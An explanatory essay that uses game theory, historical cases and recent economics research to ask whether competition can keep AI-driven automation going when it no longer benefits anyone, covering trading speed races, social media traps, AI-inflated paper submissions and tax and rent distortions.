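# Can competition keep AI-driven automation going after it has stopped serving anyone?

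## What would it mean for automation to continue in nobody's interest?

Automation means having machines or software do tasks that people did for pay. Firms automate to cut costs, or to make something faster or better than their competitors can. Economists have mostly regarded this as good on the whole because, although some workers lose their jobs and some firms close, goods get cheaper over time and most people get richer. Artificial intelligence has revived an older worry that fear of falling behind rivals might keep firms automating after it has stopped doing anyone any good. AI can take over parts of almost any kind of work, and both the companies that build it and the companies that buy it have this fear.

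If a course of action harms everybody, including the people who carry it out, they have a reason to stop. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has a standard explanation for why nobody does, which an example with two imaginary firms can show.

### Two firms and one decision

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each can automate heavily or hold back. The table gives invented figures for their yearly profits in millions, with firm A's first.

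| | Firm B holds back | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| **Firm A automates** | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B holds back, A earns 12 million by automating and 10 million by not automating. If B automates, A earns 8 million by automating and 6 million by not. Automating earns A an extra 2 million either way, so its managers don't need to guess what B will do. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a participant whatever the others do. B faces the same figures, so both firms automate and earn 8 million each, though both would prefer the 10 million each would have earned if neither had automated.

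This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice, whatever the others do, leaves all sides worse off than mutual restraint would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor offers two arrested robbers terms under which each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both do better if both keep quiet than if both confess.

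The outcome in which both firms automate is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only their own. A firm that stops alone falls from 8 to 6. Automation can therefore continue even though both firms would prefer that both stop, because each firm controls only its own choice.

The trap arises from an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the person deciding. Each decision to automate adds 2 to the firm that makes it and takes 4 from the other firm (from 10 to 6, or from 12 to 8), but managers consider only their own firm's gain. In the model of AI layoffs that economists argued over in 2026, the cost to others is the lost spending of dismissed workers.

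This can happen without anyone being ignorant or unusually greedy. Both firms can read the whole table. A promise from B to hold back doesn't help, because A earns more by automating even if it fully believes B.

The game changes if a lone automator earns 9 instead of 12, say because the software is expensive and some customers dislike it. If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, earning 10 instead of 9. If B automates, A still does better by automating, earning 8 instead of 6. The game now has two Nash equilibria, one where both firms hold back and one where both automate, and both firms prefer the first. This is a coordination game, which philosophers often call a stag hunt or an assurance game. Trust alone could end the problem here, because once each firm believes the other will hold back, neither has a reason to automate, and no fines or inspections are needed.

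Getting that trust may still be hard. If A's managers think there is a probability *p* that B holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*) to them and automating is worth 9*p* + 8(1 − *p*). Restraint is worth more only when *p* is above two thirds. At even odds automating is worth more, 8.5 against 8, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an equilibrium that does better at even odds "risk-dominant". Restraint is harder to justify with more firms. With ten, if one automator is enough to spoil restraint for the rest, a firm has to be about 96 percent sure of each of its nine rivals separately.

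One eager firm can also be enough to bring an industry to the bad outcome, even if most of the other firms have no real temptation to start. Suppose A would earn 12 by automating alone, while B would earn only 9. A automates whatever B does. B would have held back if A had, but it expects A to automate and does the same, because it earns 8 if both automate and 6 if only A does.

Firms compete with the same rivals year after year, which gives them more reason to hold back. Suppose each firm in the original game holds back until the other automates, and then automates for good. Automating first earns a firm 2 extra this year but costs it 2 in every later year, so restraint is more profitable for any firm that values next year's profit at more than half of this year's. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an early experiment in 1950 in which two colleagues played a prisoner's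 dilemma a hundred times in a row without settling into constant defection. But the threat of retaliation works only if each side can see what the other has done and a lead won in one round doesn't last forever. People who worry about races between AI developers tend to doubt that the second condition holds.

### Four claims that sound alike

The table counts the profits of two firms. "Nobody's interest" is a claim about people, and writers use it for at least four different things:

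1. Everyone does worse than they would under a joint restraint that was feasible.
2. Everyone does worse than before the automation began.
3. Some people gain, but no participant endorses the result.
4. No human beneficiaries remain.

Automation can leave everyone worse off than they could have been without leaving them worse off than before. Suppose each firm earns 7 before automation, 10 if firms hold back and automate only the tasks where the machine is far cheaper, and 8 if they automate heavily. Workers as a group get 50, 54 and 51 in the same three cases. If competition pushes firms into heavy automation, everyone is better off than before but worse off than if firms had held back. Economists call this outcome Pareto-dominated, meaning that a feasible alternative is better for some and worse for nobody. If firms had started at 9 and workers at 53, heavy automation would also have left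 everyone worse off than before.

Rising incomes are strong evidence against the claim that everyone is worse off than before, but they don't refute the claim that everyone is worse off than they would be under joint restraint. Nobody has observed a world with joint restraint to compare with ours. This also makes the second claim hard to prove, which is probably why so much of the argument relies on models.

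The word "feasible" also matters. If restraint requires a foreign competitor to sign an agreement and it never will, then the 10 was never available. Everyone could be worse off than before without having passed up any feasible joint restraint.

A different test is whether people endorse the outcome. A manager can collect a bonus for cutting a department and still vote for a law that would have stopped every firm in the industry, including their own, from making such cuts. Because the manager would lose the bonus if the practice ended, the outcome need not be Pareto-dominated, and an economist looking only at payoffs might find nothing wrong with it. The relevant evidence is what people choose when the choice binds everyone. What they do when it binds only themselves reveals little, because in a prisoner's dilemma people who endorse the outcome act the same way as people who reject it.

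The strongest claim by far is that no human beneficiaries remain, meaning that production continues even though nobody lives on its wages, receives its dividends or uses its goods. A single shareholder who still benefits would refute it. Proving any of the other three claims would not prove this one, even in part.

### Whose interests count

The people in question are workers, consumers, owners and managers, plus the citizens on whose behalf states act. Most adults belong to several of these groups. A dismissed bookkeeper may pay less for software and hold shares in the former employer through a pension fund, yet still be much worse off overall. A claim about "everyone" therefore has to be true of each person's combined gains and losses. That includes people who have little to lose from layoffs, such as a retired homeowner on a state pension who mostly notices the lower prices.

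Leaving a group out can reverse the conclusion. The two firms in the table would both gain by agreeing to hold back, but two firms that agreed to keep prices high would also gain, at their customers' expense. In the robbers' story, the public presumably prefers that both robbers confess. A prisoner's dilemma among firms is bad for the firms, but whether it is bad for anyone else depends on what the firms compete over.

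The list leaves out a firm's survival because a firm is a legal arrangement, not a person, and its survival matters to the extent that it pays, supplies or returns money to someone. "We had to automate to survive" is a common explanation, and it may correctly account for the decision, but it doesn't show who benefits. A company can survive a decade of price cuts and layoffs and end up with lower dividends and a tenth of the staff it had at the start.

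A firm's survival can benefit the workers who keep their jobs. The essayist John Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, imagines a well-meaning boss who lays off part of the workforce so that the firm stays open for the rest. The boss couldn't avoid this for long, because a firm that stops making profits soon comes under pressure from its bankers. Ganz sees governments in a similar position, each unwilling to let its country fall behind. But a state's success, like a firm's, counts here only for what it does for people. A national lead in AI can serve citizens by keeping them from being at the mercy of a better-equipped rival.

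### Where the idea comes from

Karl Marx illustrated the basic mechanism with a numerical example in *Capital Volume One* (1867). A day's work yields 12 articles that cost a shilling (twelve pence) each to make. One capitalist finds a way to make 24 in the same time, which lowers the cost to ninepence each. He sells them at tenpence, undercutting his rivals and still making an extra penny on each article. The rivals then have to adopt the method or lose their customers, and once they all use it, the extra penny disappears. Marx called this pressure a "coercive law of competition" and insisted that the treatment of workers did not depend on the good or ill will of the individual employer.

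Marx's best evidence is in a footnote. In 1863, he reports, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, Wedgwood among them, petitioned for a law to restrict their own use of child labour. They deplored the practice and stated that no agreement among the manufacturers could prevent it. Later editions add a case from Blackburn, where mill owners did agree to shorten their hours for a fixed period that ended in 1871. The wealthier firms used this period to expand at the expense of the small ones, and the small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and offered money towards it.

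Marx argued that competition compels capitalists to automate, but not that everyone loses as a result. He thought that when competition makes the necessities workers live on cheaper, labour becomes cheaper too, and capitalists as a class gain. Ganz drew the parallel with AI in August 2026, reading that year's model of AI layoffs as coercive competition restated in the language of conventional economics. He also saw a limit to the parallel, because the harm in the model is closer to what worried the economist John Maynard Keynes. Wages are a cost to the firm that pays them, but they are also income for people who buy from other firms, so if every firm cuts wages at once, sales fall for all of them. That fall in sales is needed to explain why owners lose too.

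*The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, gives the standard example of the many-player version. Herdsmen share an open pasture. Each one keeps the whole return on an extra cow and bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so each keeps adding cows until the pasture fails. The best use of a pasture still involves some grazing, and likewise the case against excessive automation is not a case for having none. The ruin is also not inevitable. Elinor Ostrom won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for work that, according to Wikipedia's *Tragedy of the commons*, documented communities that looked after shared resources without rules from above. But those communities regulated who had access, and it isn't obvious who could do that for a technology on general sale.

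Much of the AI discussion takes its vocabulary from *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (2014). Alexander uses Moloch, a god of child sacrifice, to represent any competition in which people can get ahead by giving up something they value. Once some people do, the others follow, and everyone ends up in roughly the same relative position as before but without the thing they valued. The essay's most extreme case is a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses or fails to enforce the rule. Every citizen hates the system, but it persists. In game-theory terms, the country is stuck in a coordination game, because if everyone stopped together, nobody would want to start again. Alexander doesn't distinguish such cases from true prisoner's dilemmas, in which people would want to start again. He argues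 more broadly that spare resources, physical limits and people's ability to coordinate have so far kept these traps in check, and that technology weakens all three.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that this is too pessimistic, because it seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and that moving from 100 percent selfish to 95 percent would change a good deal. The two-firm game allows a rough check. Managers who gave their rival's profit 5 percent of the weight they gave their own would value joint restraint at 10.5 and automating alone at 12.3, so they would still automate. They would hold back only if that weight passed 50 percent. But if automating alone paid 10.1 instead of 12, a 5 percent weight would make restraint the better reply to restraint, at 10.5 against 10.4, and the firms would be back in the game that trust can solve.

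## Where has competition already trapped people in something they would pay to end?

The profits in the two-firm game are invented, but economists have measured a few real traps of the same kind. For high-speed share trading and social media, they have also estimated how much getting out would be worth to people. Scientific publishing may be a newer case. Nobody has estimated its cost in money, but the monthly counts of papers are public, and AI is driving them up.

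### A race measured in millionths of a second

Trading firms replaced most human share dealers with software years before the current wave of AI, and then kept spending to make the software faster. Speed determines who profits when news changes a share's value. A market maker, for example, is a firm that is always ready to buy and sell a share and makes its money from the difference between its two prices (the spread). Suppose it is offering to sell at £10.00 when public news makes the share worth £10.02. It sends the exchange a message cancelling the offer, while every other fast firm sends one accepting it. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so unless the cancellation arrives first, the market maker loses 2p a share to the firm that beat it. If the market maker is one of five equally fast firms in the race, it loses four times out of five. It covers these losses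 by keeping a wider spread, which ordinary investors such as pension funds pay when they trade.

Economists call this latency arbitrage ("latency" means delay). Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied a related form in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. A futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York both follow the same index of large American companies, so their prices should move together. Over a few thousandths of a second they don't, and a firm that buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one makes a nearly riskless profit. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, so firms had to be about fourteen times faster to make nearly the same profit from a typical gap.

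That speed was expensive. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) gives the example of a privately built $300 million cable from 2010 that cut about three milliseconds off the round trip between Chicago and New York. Buying a faster connection makes sense for each firm separately. Suppose two equally fast firms share a yearly prize of 10 million, and a faster connection costs 3 million a year. A firm that buys it alone takes the whole prize and keeps 7 instead of 5. If its rival buys too, the firm keeps 2, but it would get nothing if it went without. So both firms buy, and they end up equally fast again, with 2 each instead of 5.

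The whole race was hard to measure because ordinary market data contain only the orders that succeeded. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* compares this to seeing the winner of a race but none of the losers. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used 2.2 billion messages that firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. For the hundred largest British companies, they found about one race per minute in each share. The most common length was 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of all trading volume.

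The average race was worth only about half of the smallest step by which a price can move. Across all trading, this came to roughly half a basis point, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design without the races would cut investors' cost of trading, meaning what they lose to spreads and price movements, by 17 percent. Extrapolating from one exchange over two months, they put the sums at stake in the world's share markets at about $5 billion a year. That figure measures the prize and not how much of it firms use up on cables and chips, although competition for a fixed prize tends to push spending towards its full value.

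Who would gain from ending the race depends on how it ends. If all the firms froze their speed and went on sharing the prize, they would save the cost of the equipment, so racing leaves them worse off as a group than joint restraint would. Investors would gain nothing from such a freeze because they would still pay the wider spread. They would gain only if the prize disappeared, and then the firms that are best at winning it would lose. Six firms account for over 80 percent of the wins and losses, and they would probably object. Everyone could come out ahead only if somebody compensated the losing firms.

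The figures also don't show that investors are worse off than before trading became automatic. Romero notes that defenders of high-speed trading credit it with making markets more efficient and shares easier to buy and sell. The 17 percent figure compares current trading with computerised trading without the races, so investors today could still be paying less than investors did before automation.

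### A way out that few exchanges took

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges use frequent batch auctions instead of handling messages one at a time. In such an auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at the single price at which the quantity on offer equals the quantity wanted. A firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals benefits only if the news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond of the interval, which happens one time in a thousand. When several firms see the news in time and all want the market maker's outdated £10.00 offer, they have to outbid each other, so their profit shrinks as the price rises towards £10.02. An ordinary investor would hardly notice the wait of a tenth of a second.

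Budish and colleagues also recommended batching to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, and argued that it would probably make sudden small crashes less likely too. Few exchanges adopted batching. Cboe, an exchange operator, introduced periodic auctions for European shares in 2015, but ran them alongside continuous trading. Taiwan's stock exchange, which used to match orders in batches every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

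Exchanges are best placed to end the race, but they earn money from it by selling the fast data feeds and the space beside their own computers that racing firms need. The harm is also spread thinly, and a loss of 50p on a £10,000 trade is unlikely to make a pension saver complain to a regulator.

### Paying for everybody to log off

Social media is a different kind of race, in which people join because others have joined. Economists normally take a person's use of a product as evidence that it benefits them. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this with more than a thousand American college students. They measured what access to a platform is worth to a student while everyone else stays on it, and separately what the platform's existence is worth to that student. The usual measures treat these two values as the same.

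The experimenters first asked students who used TikTok or Instagram how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while other students carried on as usual. A computer generated an offer, and a selected student would receive it only if it was above the lowest amount that student had accepted. Overstating that amount therefore couldn't raise the payment, but could lose the student a good offer. The experimenters then repeated the question, telling students to assume that all other participants at their university would also be asked to deactivate for money. Finally, students chose whether all participants, including themselves, should deactivate, and stated how much they would pay for that or would need to receive.

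| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| To leave when the others also get an offer to leave | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| For everyone to leave together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user thus wanted $55 to quit while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $24 to have everyone quit, themselves included. The $79 difference is an estimate of how much worse it is to be the only person off TikTok than for nobody to be on it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a product market trap, and users' answers to an open question about their motives fit the idea. Among users who would rather the platform didn't exist, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok gave the fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

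About 72 percent of TikTok users still wanted money to leave when the others had an offer as well, and 60 percent would have paid for everyone to leave. At least 32 percent of users must therefore be in both groups. They are in something close to a prisoner's dilemma, because they would stay if the others were leaving but would pay for a rule that removed everyone. In a coordination game, trusting the others to leave would be enough to get them to leave too. For Instagram, the same calculation gives at least 15 percent. The match isn't perfect, because the others might not accept the offer to leave, and only about 60 percent of the students' mutual friends on Instagram were fellow college students.

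### How far to trust the prices

The experiment's biggest weakness is its sample. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users agreed to enter the deactivation study, and those who refused probably like the platforms more. Enthusiasm doesn't explain every refusal, since many people cited privacy, and 39 percent of the Instagram users who refused still said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. But the averages cover only willing participants, and Bursztyn and colleagues accept that the results can't be generalized to all students, let alone to older adults.

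Participants might also have doubted that a mass deactivation would happen, and so answered without expecting any consequences. The researchers had promised to carry one out only if they recruited two thirds of a university's students. On average, Instagram participants put the chance at about 45 percent, and those who thought it more likely placed a lower value on the platform, so doubt doesn't seem to explain the result.

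Students may also have been expressing a general dislike of technology companies or of other people staring at their phones. To check, the experimenters ran the same procedure on navigation apps such as Google Maps. Students placed a lower value on these apps in the collective question too, but it stayed well above zero, so the procedure doesn't make every app look like a trap. The result does less to rule out a specific dislike of TikTok, since few people dislike maps. The drop for maps also suggests that something other than fear of missing out lowers the collective answers, and a small effect of that kind would be enough to account for Instagram's $6.

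The follow-up policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 percent of TikTok users would pay for a four-week shutdown among participants at their university, but only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Perhaps many of them wanted only a temporary break. Instagram shows the opposite pattern, with 46 percent willing to pay and 57 percent preferring a world without the platform.

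Addiction could also keep people on an app they would rather not use. The Hamilton Project's *Understanding the costs of social media* (2026) reports an estimate by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song that addiction drives about a third of social media use. The same person can be both addicted and afraid of exclusion, but the two problems have different remedies. An addict could benefit from a blocking app even if no one else installed it, whereas someone who fears exclusion needs the others to leave as well.

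Taken at face value, the results show that many users, and TikTok users on average, are worse off than they would be if their campus didn't have the platform. This comes closer than anything in the trading data to showing that people are worse off than before. But four in ten TikTok users and more than half of Instagram users put no negative value on the platform, and the platforms' owners plainly gain. Because the average student would pay for a shutdown, the students who wanted one could in principle compensate those who didn't and still be better off, but the experiment did not count the owners' losses.

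People have started to look for ways out. According to the brief, 34 American states and the District of Columbia prohibit or restrict phones in schools, and Australia has banned social media accounts for children under 16. These rules respond mostly to worries about mental health and education, and they cover people younger than the students in the experiment. For adults, some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that works with retailers and other firms to encourage groups to take time off together. They call it an open question whether many people will adopt such schemes. Because their business depends on the trap being real, other researchers should repeat the measurements.

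### Papers that cost almost nothing to write

Researchers compete for jobs, promotions and grants partly on the length and quality of their publication lists. When other researchers' lists grow, someone whose list stays the same looks worse by comparison. Each paper also takes up the time of reviewers, who are usually unpaid, and its authors bear little of that burden. Reviewers' attention is a shared resource, like the pasture in Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons". Until recently, the effort of writing a paper limited how many were produced.

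The effect of removing that limit is visible at arXiv, a free online repository where scientists post papers before, or instead of, journal publication. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors was submitting many low-quality papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

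On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

One month is weak evidence. October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose only about 1 percent, which is slower than the average monthly growth of the previous two years. The cap might have slowed growth. But the day after it was announced, the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noted that the limit applies only to the person who submits, so a large group can get around it by rotating the job among its co-authors. We also can't tell from a total whether the papers that moderators most wanted to be rid of have become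 rarer.

A conference rule may also have added to the October figure. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, required authors to post every paper on arXiv before its November 2 submission deadline. Many would have done so eventually, but the rule gave them a reason to do it in October.

STOC's organisers also faced a sharp rise in submissions. They had received about 800 for each of the two previous meetings, and STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. Submissions to comparable events had grown by a half or two thirds in a year, and those to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, had gone from 20,000 to 60,000. The committee limited each author to five papers, made submissions public under their authors' names, and required a video in which a human author explains the work. In November the public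 list showed 1,665 papers for STOC, about twice the usual number and above the predicted range. The count may fall, because organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. The committee has 99 members, so each would have about 17 papers to read if every paper had one reader, and papers normally need more than one.

The video is probably the cleverest of these rules. A limit on the number of submissions holds back careful and careless authors alike. Explaining a proof for twenty minutes takes little effort for someone who understands it, but a great deal for someone who asked a model for it. STOC also allows reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The video therefore returns some of the work to the people who had been passing it to reviewers.

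### Researchers also gain

These problems don't make AI bad for research overall. arXiv and STOC both let authors use it, and some of the papers the STOC committee complains about solve important problems, though their authors can't explain the solutions. A correct proof is useful even if its author doesn't understand it. Avasthi (2026), who criticises arXiv's cap, argues that researchers can now go from a question to a result in days, that the result is still human science, and that arXiv has tied the amount of science entering the record to the hours its volunteers can spare. On this view, checking is in short supply and needs to improve.

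The objection is reasonable, but while faster checking would reduce the work each extra paper creates, researchers would still gain by having more papers than their competitors. So the evidence supports the modest claim that researchers would be better off if they all kept AI's help but submitted fewer, better papers. It doesn't show that they are worse off than before AI, and nobody has asked them what they would pay to go back.

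The STOC rules give some evidence of what researchers in the field endorse. The rules bind everyone who submits, and a committee of researchers adopted them by a vote. Such a choice helps distinguish people who like competing from people who only take part. But committee members feel the burden of reviewing more than most authors do, so their vote may not reflect what most authors want. The organisers of FOCS, another major conference in the field, are surveying their whole community until January 4, 2027, about changes to reviewing and format, which may give a broader answer.

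### From single markets to the whole economy

In each case someone sets the rules, and what that party gains from the competition largely explains what happened next. Exchanges sell speed, and most kept continuous trading. Social media companies sell advertisers their users' attention, and the restrictions on them have come from governments and schools. More papers mainly mean more work for arXiv, which changed its rules within about two years of the surge, without waiting for a law. Automation across an economy has no equivalent of arXiv. A firm can replace its bookkeepers with software without anyone's permission, and the companies that sell the software profit from the competition, as the exchanges do.

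These competitions also differ from automation in what the competitors gain. A trading firm wants to be first, a student wants not to be left out, and a researcher wants a longer publication list than the next candidate. Much of what each one gains is someone else's loss, so the rest of the world would lose little if they all held back. A factory that automates usually makes its product cheaper as well, and an agreement to hold back would deny customers that benefit. So the case for restraint is harder to prove for automation than for trading a few microseconds faster.

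Automation also differs from these cases in how it does harm. Laid-off workers spend less, which can hurt companies in unrelated industries, where no exchange or conference committee is in a position to notice. High-speed traders widen spreads, TikTok users leave non-users isolated, and authors give others more to read, but none of these harms comes from lost wages. Whether the lost spending outweighs the savings from automation depends on how much a firm saves by replacing a worker and where that worker used to spend money.

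## Why would a firm replace workers when the gain is small?

A firm can automate too much even if it has no competitors. Its managers decide whether to replace a worker by comparing the cost of employing that person with the cost of a machine. When someone stays in a job, the economy as a whole gives up the value of what that person would otherwise do, in another job or at home. If employing the person costs the firm more than that value, a machine can save the firm money while wasting resources overall. Economists have proposed several reasons for such a gap, and *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) points out that these would distort a firm's decisions even in isolation.

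### Machines that are cheaper only after tax

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that US taxes take about 25.5 percent of what an employer spends on a worker, mostly through payroll and income tax. They put the tax rate on equipment and software at about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after a tax reform in 2017. About half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s came from more generous depreciation allowances, which let firms deduct a machine's cost from their taxable profits sooner. The 2017 reform let them deduct the whole cost in the first year.

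Labour is also taxed more broadly, on nearly everything the employer pays, while a machine is taxed only on the return investors earn after depreciation. Suppose a worker will do a job for no less than $40,000 a year after tax. A machine that does the same job costs $200,000, loses $40,000 in value each year, and has to earn its investors 4 percent a year after tax ($8,000).

| Yearly cost | Worker | Machine |
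|---|---|---|
| Before tax | $40,000 | $48,000 |
| Tax, at 25.5 percent and 10 percent | $13,700 | $900 |
| Cost to the firm | $53,700 | $48,900 |

The machine costs $8,000 more than the worker before tax, but after tax the firm saves $4,800 a year by buying it. Taxing both at 25.5 percent wouldn't change the firm's decision. The tax on the machine would be about $2,700, and the machine would still be $3,000 cheaper, because most of its yearly cost is loss of value.

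The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objects that this argument leaves out the productive work people can do after a machine replaces them. The objection is a good one, because whether the machine in the example is wasteful depends on what the worker does next. If the worker moves to another job that costs the new employer $53,700, the work there is presumably worth at least that much. The economy then spends $48,000 on the machine and gets $53,700 worth of extra work, so the machine is a good purchase. If the worker ends up at home, the machine is wasteful, because the economy has spent $48,000 to give someone free time worth $40,000.

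So the tax argument depends on automation lowering employment, as it does in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. They estimate that, under the best taxes in their model, firms would automate about 4 percent fewer tasks and employment would be 4 percent higher. But the welfare gain would equal only a 0.38 percent rise in consumption, partly because people who return to work give up time they also valued.

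The tax rates are open to dispute. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the Congressional Budget Office reports higher taxes on capital because it leaves out the temporary extra allowances and uses the official corporate rate instead of what companies pay. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, rejected a similar comparison made in an MIT report and warned that heavier taxes on machinery would hold back wages.

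### Automation that barely pays

The firm in the example saves 9 percent of the cost of the job. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation", technology that displaces workers without raising productivity much. The self-checkout machine is the usual example. According to Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019), the two economists were already arguing that automation since the 1980s had worsened inequality, held down wages and hurt productivity, while most studies at the time predicted robots would create more jobs than they destroyed.

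Suppose a bookkeeper costs a firm $50,000 a year, and her next job would pay $8,000 less. If software that costs $10,000 replaces her, the firm saves $40,000, which can go into lower prices, dividends or new projects that employ other people. The gain is five times her loss, so the winners could compensate her and still be well ahead. If the software costs $49,000, the firm still buys it because it saves $1,000, even though she loses $8,000.

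So-so automation would do little harm if the bookkeeper could easily find another $50,000 job. Small savings become a problem when something else, such as a tax, raises the wage above the value of the worker's time elsewhere. Leaving the last tasks it automates to people would then cost the firm almost nothing, but could benefit those people a lot.

AI may have fewer so-so uses than the self-checkout machine, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research that finds substantial productivity gains from AI. But better technology doesn't eliminate so-so automation. As software gets cheaper, firms extend it to more tasks until they reach ones where it only just beats a person. Automating those last tasks is so-so by definition, even if automating the first ones saved a lot of money.

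The technology industry may also lean towards so-so automation when choosing what to invent, an argument Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas attribute to a 2020 paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo. If so, society loses the tools that engineers could have built to make workers more productive. This is harder to test than the claims about taxes because nobody can observe inventions that didn't happen.

### Savings that come out of wages

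Some jobs pay more than the same person could earn elsewhere, and economists call the extra pay a rent. A rent can arise because a union has won higher pay, a licence keeps competitors out, or the employer pays extra so that staff work hard for fear of losing the job. Higher pay for a rare skill or a dangerous task isn't a rent, because the worker could get it from other employers too.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that firms have the strongest reason to automate jobs with large rents, meaning jobs that pay well above what the workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a welder earns $135 a day and could earn $100 elsewhere, and a robot does the same work for $120 a day. If the firm buys the robot, it saves $15 a day, which comes out of the $35 the welder loses. The other $20 is a loss to the economy, which spends $120 on a robot to free a person whose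 work elsewhere is worth $100.

In symbols, if *w* is what a worker could earn elsewhere and *r* is the rent as a share of *w*, automation is profitable but wasteful whenever the machine's cost *c* lies between the two:

*w* < *c* < (1 + *r*)*w*

A robot that costs $90 would be worth having with or without the rent, and the firm wouldn't buy one that costs $140. A larger rent widens the range of wasteful machines that a firm will buy.

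The welder would presumably rather take a cut to $119 than lose the job, and the firm would then have no reason to buy the robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that the waste disappears if workers and firms bargain this efficiently. They assume that rents are rigid, which is plausible where a national contract sets the wage or where the extra pay is what keeps people working hard.

Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for signs of lost rents, meaning pay above a worker's next best option, in American data from 1980 to 2016. If automation mainly removed ordinary jobs, wages within a group of similar workers should fall fairly evenly. If it removed the best-paid jobs open to the group, wages should fall most near the top. They found the largest falls between the 70th and 95th percentiles of each group. They also estimated rents directly from pay differences between industries and occupations, from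 the wages people lost after a layoff, and from how rarely people quit. By these measures, automation moved workers out of jobs that paid about 35 percent more than their next best option.

Over 36 years, the cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3 percent, but the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60 to 90 percent of that gain. The net increase was 0.3 to 1.3 percent in productivity and 0.45 to 1.95 percent in consumption.

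These figures depend on how well the measures separate rents from skill, and workers who rarely quit may like the work rather than earn rents. Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for differences in working conditions and got similar results, but every measure of rents is indirect. Even on their estimates, total consumption rose slightly. The evidence therefore supports the claim that automation did much less good than it could have, but not that it left everyone worse off. The data also end before firms had today's AI, which can do the work of lawyers and programmers as well as welders. Many professional jobs need a licence, so some probably carry large rents too.

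### Workers who cannot borrow until they find work

Automation can also come too fast, even if every machine is eventually worth having. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) starts from the facts that people who lose their jobs take time to move into another occupation and can rarely borrow against the wages they expect to earn there.

Suppose a clerk who earned $40,000 is dismissed and will get $20,000 this year while she retrains, then $38,000 a year. She might give up $1,500 of next year's pay for an extra $1,000 now. The firm can borrow at 4 percent, so it would give up $1,000 now for anything over $1,040 next year. Both would gain if the firm automated a year later and she repaid the firm out of her future wages, but nobody offers such a contract. The firm times its investment by its own interest rate, which doesn't reflect how badly she needs money this year.

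In the model, a government could in principle combine a tax on automation with help for job changers so that displaced workers gain and nobody else loses, which would make full-speed automation Pareto-dominated. Beraja and Zorzi also fitted a richer version of the model to American data, including wages by occupation since 1980. Left alone, firms complete half of the automation in 16 years, while the best pace in the model takes 22. The slower pace gives workers in automated occupations a gain equivalent to 0.8 percent more consumption, but other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent. Society as a whole gains 0.2 percent.

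So not everybody would choose the pace that Beraja and Zorzi recommend. Their argument also doesn't justify less automation in the long run, because the reason for delay disappears once people have found new work. If AI displaces people over five years instead of several decades, more will be looking for work at the same time, and the case for delay probably gets stronger. But the estimates are based on slower change in the past.

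### What investors rewarded at Block

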